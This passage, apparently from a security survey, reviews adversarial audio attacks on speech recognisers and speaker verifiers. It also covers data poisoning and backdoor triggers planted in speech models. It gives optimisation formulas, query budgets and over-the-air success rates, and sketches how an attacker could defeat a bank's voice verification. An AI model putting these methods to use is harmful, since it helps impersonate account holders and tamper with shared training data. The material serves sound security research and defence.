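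Attacks transfer inconsistently between unrelated models. According to *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), untargeted attacks computed on one recogniser trained with temporal classification raised the word error rate of another from 2% to as much as 19%. Against a small Whisper model, which generates text word by word like a language model, four versions of the attack left the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports transfer between Whisper models of different sizes and from Whisper to recognisers trained with temporal classification. Instead of adding noise to the waveform, that attack alters speech features from a self-supervised model and uses a neural vocoder to turn them back into sound. The kind of change may therefore matter as much as the similarity of the models, as the rival survey had argued in 2021. But both 2026 attacks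 are untargeted, and neither shows that an attacker could make an unrelated recogniser output a chosen sentence.

### Defences against an attacker who knows them

A defence can seem to work well until an attacker optimises the audio to defeat it too. Abdullah and colleagues call such an attacker adaptive. Their 2020 survey listed a single published defence against optimised attacks on speech recognition, a detector by Yang and colleagues, and recorded its success only against attackers who didn't know about it.

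**Random noise** is the simplest way to disturb an attack. Carlini and Wagner found that noise too weak to affect normal transcripts was enough to undo their quietest examples. The linear recogniser from the beginning of this section shows why this works and how an attacker can overcome it. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each sample, ten times the size of the attacker's changes, the score varies with a standard deviation of $0.01\times0.01\times\sqrt{16{,}000}\approx0.013$. An example that exceeds the threshold by only 0.005 will fall back below it about a third of the time, while one that exceeds it by 0.05 will almost always stay above it. The extra 10 dB lets an attacker who expects the noise exceed the threshold by a larger margin.

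**Resynthesis** is harder to get around. A neural vocoder reduces the recording to a compact description and generates new speech from it, which discards much of the fine detail where the attack is hidden. Żelasko and colleagues tested this with the WaveGAN vocoder and let the attacker optimise through both the vocoder and the recogniser. The word error rate against the attacker's target phrase remained high, so the attacker could not get that phrase, but the recogniser may still have transcribed the speech incorrectly.

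**Diffusion purification** uses a model trained to remove noise from speech gradually. The defender adds a little random noise to partly drown out the attacker's pattern, and the model then removes both. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that this protected audio classifiers better than earlier defences did, including against adaptive attacks, but took more time and computing power. Classifiers only pick one label from a list, so these results may not apply to transcripts. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) applied the method to sentences. Adding noise in just two steps reduced the success of white-box attacks to 0.00%, and more steps caused more errors on clean speech. White-box attackers have access to the recogniser but may not have optimised their attacks through the purifier, so this figure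 does not establish that the defence stops adaptive attacks.

**Adversarial training** changes the recogniser itself. At every step, the developer computes the most damaging change to each recording and trains the model to transcribe the recording correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct transcript and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed.

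Nafez and colleagues tried adversarial training on their fine-tuned recognisers and found some of the loss of accuracy that Abdullah and colleagues had warned about. The average word error rate fell from 92.6% to 42.8% under attack, but rose from 16.4% to 20.3% on clean speech. Nafez and colleagues argue that this training is stricter than necessary, because the model has to resist every possible change although the attacker can only compute those that work on the public original. Their own method, TransferBreaker, concentrates on those changes by training on attacks computed on the public model, along with some computed on both models together. It also penalises the private model if an attack shifts its internal representation of a recording too far. With TransferBreaker, the error rate was 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech.

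Nafez and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who uses TransferBreaker to train a defended copy of the public model on separate data, then computes the attack on that copy. In Polish and Portuguese, this attack produced error rates of 37% to 49%, depending on the recogniser, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks computed on the public model. The defence still helped a great deal, but more than a third of the words were wrong.

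Defenders also have to guess how an attack will change the speech. The feature-based attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* remained effective against almost all the defences tested, and Yu and colleagues report that SMACK evaded the leading defences of 2023. Many defences assume that an attack adds a faint signal to the speech, but an attack that changes the rhythm of a sentence leaves no such signal to remove.

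### Adversarial audio outside the laboratory

The attacks described here were all research experiments, which can show that an attack is possible but not whether criminals use it. Carlini and Wagner considered their recordings a "limited real-world threat" because they failed when played over the air. Two years later, Abdullah and colleagues concluded that most attacks on speech systems could not be used against real products because they needed inside knowledge, failed over the air or did not transfer to other models.

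Some of these obstacles have since shrunk. SMACK needs only transcripts, and the attacks on fine-tuned recognisers need only the public model. But someone who wants a smart speaker to open a door usually has easier options, such as playing an ordinary recording while nobody is at home. Adversarial audio makes more sense for someone who wants their own speech transcribed incorrectly. The Kenansville attack already did this without optimisation, and an untargeted attack computed on a public recogniser could also do it. This would be hard to detect, because anyone who read the garbled transcript would probably blame the recogniser.

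## Adversarial audio against speaker verification (2018–2026)

To fool a speaker verifier, an attacker only has to raise a single score above a threshold, whereas making a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence requires getting every word right. The attacker can speak in his own voice and add adversarial noise to the recording so that the verifier accepts him as the victim.

### Moving an embedding past the threshold

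Imitation, replay, synthesis and voice conversion raise the score by producing sound that resembles the victim's voice. Adversarial audio raises the score directly. Let $S(x)$ be the score of a recording $x$ against the victim's enrolled speech, and $\theta$ the threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, search for a change $\delta$ to the recording that solves

$$\text{minimise}\;\;\max\big(\theta-S(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

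The cap $\epsilon$ limits the change to any one sample. If the threshold is 0.70 and the attacker's own voice scores 0.30, the quantity to minimise starts at 0.40 and falls to zero when the score reaches the threshold. A positive $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the score exceeds the threshold by that margin.

A recording can satisfy the formula without sounding like the victim, or even being closer to the victim than to the attacker in the embedding space. Suppose the victim's embedding is (3, 4), the attacker's is (4, −3), and the verifier accepts cosine scores of 0.70 or more. The attacker's unaltered voice scores 0. If he alters the recording so that its embedding becomes (7, 1), it scores 0.707 against both the victim and his own original voice. The verifier compares the recording only with the victim's embedding, so it accepts him.

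### One step against an end-to-end verifier

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues knew of no earlier adversarial attack on speaker verification when they published *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples* (2018). They attacked a system that followed the "OK Google" design, in which one network learns both the embedding and the comparison. Its recurrent layers turn the new recording and each enrolment recording into embeddings. The system then averages the enrolment embeddings and computes the cosine between this average and the new recording's embedding. A final layer turns the cosine into a probability, so training also sets the decision threshold.

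They used the fast gradient sign method, the single step that Carlini and Wagner also tried against DeepSpeech:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell\big)$$

Here $x$ is the speech features and $\ell$ is the verifier's training loss, which the step increases. For example, with $\epsilon=0.25$ and gradients of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3, the features 2, −1 and 0.5 become 2.25, −1.25 and 0.75. One such step was usually enough against a verifier, though it could not make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence.

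| Speech collection | Features | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO | Mel-band energies | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO | Cepstral coefficients | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT | Mel-band energies | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT | Cepstral coefficients | 1.73% | 82.08% |

In these white-box tests, Kreuk and colleagues gave the altered features directly to the network, so the table measures how sensitive the network is to those changes, not how well an altered recording would fool it. For their other experiments, they rebuilt sound from the features. Eight listeners tried to tell altered from unaltered recordings and were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But both versions had been rebuilt this way, which can degrade speech, so the altered version may have been easier to tell from the original recording.

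The reconstructed audio also worked against networks other than the one used to compute it. Recordings computed using a network trained on NTIMIT with mel-band energies raised the false acceptance rate of a second network, trained on YOHO with cepstral coefficients, from 12% to 46%. When the two networks shared training data and differed only in features, the rate rose from 16% to 46%.

The targeted verifiers were weak, judging only 82% to 88% of unaltered test pairs correctly. This was probably because YOHO contains only about 15.6 hours of speech, while the original "OK Google" system was trained on 333 hours. Kreuk and colleagues left open whether verifiers without neural networks were also vulnerable.

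### The same attack on Gaussian mixtures

*Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) applied the single-step method to i-vector verifiers, which contain no neural network. The method needs a gradient, which an i-vector score has because every step in its calculation is differentiable.

The verifier first works out how much of each frame $x$ to assign to each bell curve $i$ of the background model:

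$$\gamma_i(x)=\frac{w_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}$$

If two equally weighted curves have centres at 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a frame at 1.0 is split equally between them. If an attacker moves the frame to 1.1, the second curve's share rises to 55%. A small change to the frame always produces a small, calculable change in the shares.

Adding up the shares over all frames gives a matrix $N$, and adding up the frames' distances from the centres, weighted by the shares, gives a vector $\tilde f$. The i-vector is then

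$$w=\big(I+T^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}NT\big)^{-1}\,T^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\tilde f$$

where $T$ is the matrix from the earlier formula for i-vectors, $\Sigma$ contains the spreads of the bell curves and $I$ is the identity matrix. Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis compares two i-vectors by computing how much more probable they are if one person produced both than if two people did. All of this consists of exponentials, sums, products and a matrix inverse. The chain rule, which backpropagation applies to the layers of a network, works on these steps as well.

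Li and colleagues trained their verifiers on 1,211 speakers and tested them on 40 others. One verifier used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and another used the log power spectrum.

| Size of the step | False acceptances, cepstral coefficients | False acceptances, log spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.20% | 10.24% |
| 0.3 | 82.91% | 96.78% |
| 1 | 96.87% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 18.14% | 99.64% |
| 10 | 16.65% | 69.95% |

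Large steps work less well because the gradient is accurate only near the original recording. Li and colleagues suggest that beyond some point the change acts like ordinary noise. In their listening test, eight people told the original and altered recordings apart 51.5% of the time with a step of 1 on the log spectrum.

These false acceptance rates are about as high as those for the end-to-end network. The two studies used different data and features, so their results don't establish which design is weaker, but they show that the attack can work on a verifier without a neural network.

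### Attacking with scores alone

In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen and colleagues used their black-box attack, FakeBob, to compare older and newer verifiers more directly. FakeBob changes the waveform itself, and the attacker estimates the gradient from the verifier's scores and decisions.

At each step the software generates 25 random noise patterns and their 25 negatives. It adds each one faintly to the current recording and asks the verifier to score all 50 versions. If $u_j$ is a noise pattern, $\sigma$ its strength, $m$ the number of patterns and $f$ the quantity to minimise, the estimate is

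$$\nabla f\approx\frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}f(x+\sigma u_j)\,u_j$$

If the attacker tests only one pattern $u$ and its negative at a strength of 0.001, and the loss is 0.30 for $u$ and 0.26 for $-u$, the estimated gradient is $\frac{0.30-0.26}{2\times0.001}\,u=20u$. The loss rises in the direction of $u$, so the attacker moves the recording slightly in the opposite direction. A single pair gives a very rough estimate, but the errors partly cancel over 50 patterns and many steps.

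The attacker also has to find the threshold. He starts with a recording that the verifier rejects and raises its score in small steps until the verifier accepts it. The first accepted score is at or just above the threshold. For one i-vector system with a threshold of 1.45, this procedure gave 1.47.

| Verifier | Neural network | Success | Average queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | No | 99% | 1,950 | 4 minutes |
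| i-vector | No | 99% | 4,200 | 34 minutes |
| x-vector | Yes | 100% | 4,600 | 12 minutes |

No sample changed by more than 0.2% of the maximum amplitude, and the speech was about 1,400 times as powerful as the added noise. The oldest design took the fewest queries. Small changes to an ordinary recording can therefore fool a speaker verification system without a neural network, a question the attack on Sphinx had left open. The experiment used only five victims and four attackers, and its thresholds accepted about 10% of ordinary impostors. When Chen and colleagues raised the thresholds of the two older systems to the point of equal error, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

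It still helps if the attacker's voice naturally resembles the victim's. Against the i-vector verifier, attackers of the same sex as the victim needed about 1,550 queries on average, compared with about 6,750 for attackers of the other sex.

FakeBob also succeeded in every attempt against the Chinese commercial service TalentedSoft, using about 2,500 queries per attempt. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) describes the attack's running time of several minutes as a limit on its use. For an attacker targeting one account, the number of queries is probably the greater obstacle.

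### Transfer between verifiers

Microsoft's Azure service returned no numerical score, so Chen and colleagues made adversarial recordings using their own verifiers and hoped the recordings would also fool Azure. They first tested whether recordings made against one of their own systems would fool another, with a limit on the perturbation 25 times as high as before.

- Recordings computed on one i-vector system fooled five others every time. Each of the five differed from the first in one setting, such as the frame length or the number of bell curves.
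- With different training data, success fell to 67.5%.
- Against an x-vector system it was 40%, and against a Gaussian mixture verifier 5%.
- Recordings computed on the Gaussian mixture verifier did better in the other direction, fooling the i-vector system 62% of the time and the x-vector system 34% of the time.

These rates are for open-set identification, where the attacker also has to outscore other enrolled speakers. They are much higher than the rates between copies of DeepSpeech, where recordings made to be transcribed as a phrase of the attacker's choice never transferred. Olivier and colleagues argue that attacks with less exact targets transfer more easily. This may explain the difference, because moving one score past a threshold is a far less exact target than producing a whole sentence.

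The attack's success also depends on loudness. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adversarial audio computed on the log-spectrum i-vector system raised the equal error rate of an x-vector system from 6.62% to only 9.49% at the strength used in the listening test, but to 37.51% at ten times that strength. A second transfer test gave rates of 14.06% and 74.32%, but in that test they passed altered cepstral coefficients directly to the x-vector network without producing any audio.

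On Azure, 26% of FakeBob's recordings passed as the intended speaker in open-set identification. Azure's verification service, which expects a fixed phrase, was much harder to fool. It rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the remaining ten. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 10%, counting only those ten, but the rate across all 200 attempts was 0.5%.

### Attacking without queries

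Attackers can fool a verifier that reveals only its decision, but doing so can be slow and expensive. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists an attack called Occam that needs about 10,000 decisions for each recording and succeeded every time against Azure and the Chinese company Jingdong. Jingdong allowed 500 queries a day and charged 500 yuan per thousand, so one recording would take about 20 days and cost about 5,000 yuan.

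QFA2SR computes its adversarial recording without querying the target system. The attacker enrols recordings of the victim in four public verifiers, one based on i-vectors and three on neural networks, and searches for a change to the audio that fools all four.

Adding up the four losses doesn't work well, because some verifiers produce scores between −1 and 1 and others produce unbounded scores. If one loss is 40 and another is 0.4, a 1% improvement in the first counts as much as reducing the second to zero. The software therefore rescales each loss using its running average and spread. Like the attacks that average over simulated rooms, it also alters the recording at random before each calculation, by adding echo or noise, changing the speed, or deleting short stretches and narrow frequency bands. These random alterations generally contributed most to the improvement.

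In fixed-phrase verification, QFA2SR fooled Azure in 62% of attempts and Jingdong in 66%, compared with 13% and 12% for a standard transfer attack. In open-set identification, it succeeded in 83% of attempts on Azure, 40% on iFlytek and 27% on TalentedSoft when the attacker's recordings of the victim differed from those enrolled with the service.

The added noise is quite loud. The speech was only about 12 to 15 times as powerful as the noise, and the recordings scored about 1.2 on PESQ, a measure of speech quality that runs from roughly 1 to 4.5. Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible, but listeners in their study judged only whether the recording and the victim's real voice belonged to the same person, and about 77% of the answers were no. People would probably notice the noise but not mistake the recording for the victim's voice.

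FakeBob needs no recording of the victim if the attacker can query a system where the victim is enrolled, because that system already contains a model of the victim's voice. QFA2SR works without queries but, like replay and synthesis, needs a recording of the victim.

### From the file to the loudspeaker

FakeBob's quietest recordings were too fragile to work when played through a loudspeaker, so Chen and colleagues raised the cap on the added noise from 0.002 to 0.05 for tests over the air. The attack's verification success rate on the i-vector system was 76%, compared with 99% for the much quieter digital version. At the higher cap, the speech was only about ten times as powerful as the noise. In a listening study, 85% of responses reported noise on recordings that worked over the air, compared with 11% for unaltered speech.

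Distance reduced success further, here for identification with the i-vector system in a fairly quiet room:

| Distance | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 metre | 100% | 0% |
| 2 metres | 70% | 5% |
| 4 metres | 40% | 10% |
| 8 metres | 10% | 32% |

Of the original recordings, 26% worked as files. Azure accepted 70% of the recordings played to it over the air, but all of these had already worked as files, so about 18% of the original set would have succeeded over the air.

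QFA2SR reached success rates of 60% on Google Assistant, 46% on Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie, from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room with air-conditioning noise. The tests used the voices of six volunteers. They are stronger evidence than FakeBob's because the recordings were played aloud to the assistants themselves, and the makers had not disclosed how the assistants worked.

Prompted sentences make these attacks harder, as they did replay. In *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) looked for a noise that works with any sentence. They describe apps, such as Alipay and China Construction Bank's, that ask the user to read a new text, such as random digits, and check whether the audio is a replay, whether the voice is the user's and whether the words are correct. In their attack, the impostor reads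 the text aloud while a loudspeaker beside him plays the noise.

The noise has to work with sentences the attacker has not yet spoken, so the search uses 15 recordings of his speech:

$$\text{minimise}\;\;\sum_{i=1}^{15}\max\big(\theta-S(x_i+\delta),\,-\kappa\big)+\gamma\;\text{mean}\,\big|\text{STFT}(\delta)\big|$$

The first term raises the score for every recording. The second keeps the noise weak at all frequencies so that speech recognition still gets the words right, and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) measures the frequencies in each frame. The noise is universal only across sentences, and each pair of attacker and victim needs its own.

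The attack assumes white-box access to the verifier. With digital audio, it succeeded in 96% to 99% of attempts on 40 speakers. In a meeting-room test with three volunteers, Zhang and colleagues report 100% success when attacker and victim were the same sex. The noise raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 15.0%, so most words remained recognisable. The verifier accepted all the recordings, but only 67.7% passed the replay check, so that check would have stopped about a third of the attempts.

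Zhang and colleagues had also measured the echo of that room and included it in the calculation. Needing this measurement would seriously limit an attack on someone else's smart speaker, but it would matter less for an attack on a banking app, because the attacker can choose the phone, the loudspeaker and the room.

### What a bank's system reveals to a caller

None of these experiments attacked a bank, and the researchers generally enrolled the victims themselves. A bank has little reason to tell a caller her score. She probably learns only whether the system accepted her, or even less if it transfers doubtful callers to an employee. FakeBob in its original form needs scores, so it would not work under these conditions. An attack like Occam needs only decisions, but every query would be another failed attempt on the victim's account. A bank that blocks an account after a few failures stops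 both attacks.

The most likely attacker of such a system therefore knows nothing about the model and has only a few attempts, so he has to rely on transfer. An insider who can copy the model is in a much stronger position, as is an outsider if the bank uses a commercial product that anyone can rent. The outsider could enrol recordings of the victim in his own account with the vendor, send it as many queries as he can afford, and call the bank only once. Success would then depend on whether the attack still works when the victim is enrolled with different recordings. Changing the recordings lowered QFA2SR's success rate on Azure only from 90% to 83%.

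A telephone caller could feed the adversarial audio into the line without a loudspeaker, but the telephone network would still distort it. An employee who heard the call might also become suspicious if a young man's voice asked for an elderly woman's account.

An attacker with enough recordings of the victim to use QFA2SR could clone the victim's voice instead. In a 2023 comparison by Chen and colleagues, adversarial recordings succeeded 62% of the time on Azure and 66% on Jingdong, compared with 10% and 40% for cloned speech. But the clones came from a public toolkit whose speech contained audible artefacts, so the results may not apply to better cloning systems. Kamel and colleagues consider cloning the more mature threat because it succeeds without access to the model, while adversarial audio often fails when played over the air.

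## Poisoned data, backdoors and leaks from trained models (2018–2026)

FakeBob, QFA2SR and the other attacks on speaker verifiers described so far do not change the trained model. An attacker can also interfere with training, because few companies record all their own training data or train every model from scratch. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) notes that many businesses outsource training or buy pretrained models to save money, and that this gives attackers a way in.

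Companies that train their own models often use recordings collected by others. VoxCeleb2, a popular collection for training verifiers, contains over a million utterances by about 6,000 speakers, too many for anyone to check by ear. An attacker who tampers with a published model may not need the original recordings. Kamel and colleagues report that in 2018 Liu and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in finished neural networks, using substitute training data they reconstructed from the networks themselves. They needed full access to each network, which anyone has once its developer publishes it.

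### Poisoning a background model

Reynolds and colleagues needed only two hours of speech for their background model, an amount one person could check by ear in an afternoon. Developers of older verifiers therefore had less reason to rely on data from strangers.

Poisoning, which means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data, does not require a neural network. *VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr et al., 2020) cites earlier attacks on a spam filter and on support vector machines. SyntheticPop (Kamel et al., 2025) targets a support vector machine that detects the pops a live speaker's breath makes in a microphone. Adding artificial pops to 20% of the training recordings reduces the system's accuracy from 69% to 14%. The attacker has to know how the system processes audio, and basic noise removal defeats the attack.

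Making a Gaussian mixture verifier accept a secret sound for every account would probably be harder. Suppose an attacker slips recordings of a whistle into the pooled speech, so that a few of the background model's bell curves cover it. The customer doesn't whistle during enrolment, so her speaker model keeps these curves almost unchanged. Both models give the whistle nearly the same probability, so its log-likelihood ratio is about 0, and a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

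This argument follows from the scoring formula, not from an experiment. It also leaves the question open for i-vector systems, which also learn the matrix $T$ from pooled speech.

### The attacker's choice and the developer's training

Poisoning attacks differ in whether the attacker changes the training labels, which record who is speaking or what they say. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels as well as the sound, for example by marking speaker A's recordings as speaker B's. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the sound, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. Either kind can plant a backdoor, which stays inactive until the model receives the attacker's trigger.

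Kamel and colleagues write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{D_p}\;A(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\quad\text{and}\quad|D_p|\le\epsilon\,|D_c|$$

The inner problem is ordinary training. The developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the total error on all recordings $x$ and labels $y$, without knowing that the training set contains poisoned data $D_p$ as well as clean data $D_c$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_p$ so that the trained model serves the attacker's goal $A$ as well as possible. The budget $\epsilon$ limits how much poisoned data the attacker can add.

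For example, suppose a recogniser describes each recording by one number. It has three recordings of "lock" with values 0, 1 and 2, and three of "open" with values 4, 5 and 6. Training computes the two averages, 1 and 5, and puts the boundary halfway between them at 3. An attacker wants a recording with the value 2.5, which counts as "lock", to count as "open". He adds one recording with the value 0 to the training data and labels it "open". The average for "open" falls to 3.75 and the boundary to 2.375, so 2.5 now counts as "open". The recogniser still classifies all six clean recordings correctly, so the developer's tests don't detect the attack.

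Nobody can use a formula like this to predict the outcome of training a large neural network. The attacker has to train substitute networks to find out what the poisoned data does, or use poison simple enough to work on almost any network.

### A backdoor for people who are not in the training data

A backdoor in a classifier ties a trigger to one of the labels. This does not work directly against speaker verification, because users enrol after training. They usually have no label in the training data, and the attacker does not know who they will be.

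An attacker could put the same trigger into recordings of every training speaker. But training pulls the embeddings of one person's recordings together and pushes different people's apart. A trigger shared by all speakers conflicts with this, so the network either fails to learn it or gets worse at telling people apart. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* with BadNets, an attack developed for classifiers. In three of four tests, the verifier accepted the trigger for at most 2.5% of the enrolled speakers. In the fourth, it accepted the trigger for 99.5%, but its equal error rate on clean speech rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, which a developer would probably notice.

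Their own method divides the training speakers into groups with similar voices:

1. Compute an embedding of every recording with an existing, clean network, and average the embeddings for each speaker.
2. Sort the speakers into 20 clusters.
3. Give each cluster its own trigger, a faint tone at a particular frequency, and put it into 15% of the cluster's data.
4. After the bank has trained its verifier and enrolled its customers, claim to be one of them and play the 20 triggers one after another.

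A customer who was not in the training data may still sound like the people in one cluster. If she does, that cluster's tone has an embedding close enough to hers to pass verification.

Zhai and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change anything in the training set but could not influence the training procedure and knew nothing about the customers. They tested a recurrent network and an x-vector network on TIMIT, a collection of clean read speech, and on 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, whose recordings come from YouTube.

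| Network and data | Clean equal error rate, before | After poisoning | Customers for whom a trigger passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, TIMIT | 4.3% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| Recurrent, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

Unpoisoned networks accepted the triggers for at most 4% of customers, so the poisoning clearly raised the success rate. But the last column counts a success if any of the 20 triggers passes. If exactly one trigger works for each of the 52% of customers who are vulnerable in the third row, and the bank blocks an account after three failures, an attacker who picks three triggers at random would get in about 8% of the time.

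### One voice that resembles everyone

In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted a single trigger that works for everybody. They used the fact that one embedding can be fairly close to many others that are far from each other. For example, two speakers with embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine score of 0.28, which is below the study's threshold of 0.75, so neither could pass as the other. A voice with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.8 against both, so it could pass as either speaker.

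The attacker computes the mean embedding $c_j$ of each speaker in a large public collection, using a substitute verifier, and finds the point closest to all of them on average:

$$e_p=\arg\min_e\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|e-c_j\|$$

A neural speech generator then produces a sentence about three seconds long in a voice with this embedding. The attacker adds copies of it under every speaker's name until they make up 15% of each speaker's audio, then publishes the dataset or a model trained on it. The attack requires no recording of the victim or knowledge of the bank's model, but it works only if the bank uses the attacker's data or model.

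Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained verifiers on poisoned data and enrolled 310 people who were not in it.

| Verifier | Trigger accepted before poisoning | After | Clean equal error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.75%, 5.67% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 7.83%, 6.8% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 11.3%, 7.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 6.37%, 8.7% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 9.37%, 8.46% |
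| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 5.56%, 9.63% |

Two of the verifiers accepted the trigger for more than half of the customers even before poisoning, possibly because the study used the same threshold of 0.75 for all six networks. That score may be much easier to reach on some networks than on others. For these two, the results in the middle columns reflect the average voice more than the backdoor.

The results with less poison have the same problem. Guo and colleagues report that at a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger still worked more than 40% of the time on three of the four networks. One of these was VGG-M, where the trigger had worked 52% of the time without any poison. The results for the other two, ResNet-50 and AERT, are more convincing because these networks had rejected the trigger almost every time before poisoning. The fourth network, D-Vector, did not accept the trigger for any speaker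 at rates below 9%.

The trigger still worked when played through a loudspeaker or over a telephone. The attacker first passes the trigger sentence through a simulated telephone line, which adds noise, keeps only frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz, and makes the sample values coarser. He then poisons the training data with the result. When he later plays the original sentence, the real line distorts it into something like the version the model has learned. Most of the poisoned verifiers accepted the trigger more than 80% of the time from a loudspeaker up to a metre away, and over 60% of the time on average after a real telephone call. Guo and colleagues tested the calls by running the verifiers on the audio from the receiving phone, without involving a bank.

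### Clicks, ultrasound and emotion

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses clicks, such as those of pens and keyboards, as triggers instead of a repeated sentence, which might attract attention if it recurred under thousands of names. Each click lasts 220 milliseconds and can occur anywhere in a recording. The attacker adds the click to other people's speech and relabels that speech as the target's.

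In speaker identification, where the target is one of the training speakers, poisoning only 0.85% of the training segments let a single click make other people's recordings pass as the target's 97.5% of the time. With 50 clicks for 50 targets and 16.6% of the segments poisoned, average success was between 60% and 69%, depending on how loud the clicks were. Accuracy on clean speech stayed above 91%, compared with 92.2% for the unpoisoned model. In most tests, the clicks were at least as loud as the speech.

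Verification was much harder to attack. The attacker has to know the victim in advance, find the training speaker who sounds most like her, and tie the click to that speaker. When Fortier and colleagues reused the targets from one of their identification experiments, the success rate was mostly below 20%. When they picked the 20 most similar pairs of training speaker and victim, it exceeded 90% for several pairs with a cosine score above 0.80, but the attack still failed for some similar pairs. For most people, the closest training speaker had a cosine score of only 0.50 to 0.70.

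They also report, without giving figures, that the clustering method did not work on VoxCeleb2, which casts some doubt on how far Zhai and colleagues' results extend beyond small collections. With 300 people in each of the 20 clusters instead of 25, the voices within a cluster vary much more, so a single tone may no longer be close to any of them, even though a larger collection should make it easier to find someone who sounds like the victim.

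Kamel and colleagues describe other triggers with very high reported success rates. Ultrasonic triggers reached up to 100%. Koffas and colleagues found that an inaudible trigger for speech recognisers required poisoning only about 0.5% of the training samples. Converted voices reached 99.94% with 1% of the data poisoned, but much less when the voices during the attack differed from those in training. Emotional speech reached 98.9% with 5% to 10% of the data poisoned, but real customers who are angry or upset can set off the backdoor by accident.

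An ultrasonic trigger is easy to remove. Audio with 16,000 samples per second can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, so resampling to this rate removes a trigger at 20,000 hertz. DolphinAttack avoids this because the microphone shifts the command down to speech frequencies before any resampling.

| Trigger | What the attacker has to control | Resampling and playback |
|---|---|---|
| Tones (Zhai and colleagues) | The whole training set, with 15% poisoned | Playback not tested |
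| Average voice (Guo and colleagues) | A dataset or model that the company uses | Survives a loudspeaker at up to 1 metre and a telephone call |
| Clicks (Fortier and colleagues) | Recordings and labels of some training speakers | Added digitally, playback not tested |
| Ultrasound | A small share of the training data | Resampling removes it, and it depends on the hardware |
| Converted voice, emotion | 1% to 10% of the training data | Uses speech frequencies, so resampling probably leaves it intact |

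### Changing how a recogniser transcribes one recording

VENOMAVE, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, poisons the training data so that the trained recogniser mistranscribes one recording chosen by the attacker. For example, it might transcribe a recording of someone saying "eight" as "nine". The attack uses no trigger and leaves the recording unaltered, so a detector of adversarial audio would have nothing to find.

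The target is a hybrid recogniser. The attacker first decides which hidden Markov state of "nine" the recogniser's neural network should assign to each frame of the "eight" recording. For each frame, the attacker then slightly changes the sound of training frames that belong to the chosen state.

The change exploits the network's last layer, which is linear. If a linear classifier assigns the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3) to "nine", it must also assign (2, 1) to "nine", because that point lies inside their triangle. The attacker therefore tries to surround the target frame $x_\tau$ with $P$ poisoned frames $x_p$, by moving their average towards it:

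$$\min_{\{x_p\}}\;\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\big\|\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau)-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\Phi^{(m)}(x_p)\big\|^2}{\|\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau)\|^2}$$

$\Phi^{(m)}$ denotes all the layers before the last one in the $m$-th of $M$ substitute networks. The attacker trains these networks from scratch on the current poisoned data, adjusts the frames, and then trains new networks. The more networks the poison works on, the more likely it is to work on the victim's. The attack succeeded in 43% of cases with one substitute network and in 87% with eight.

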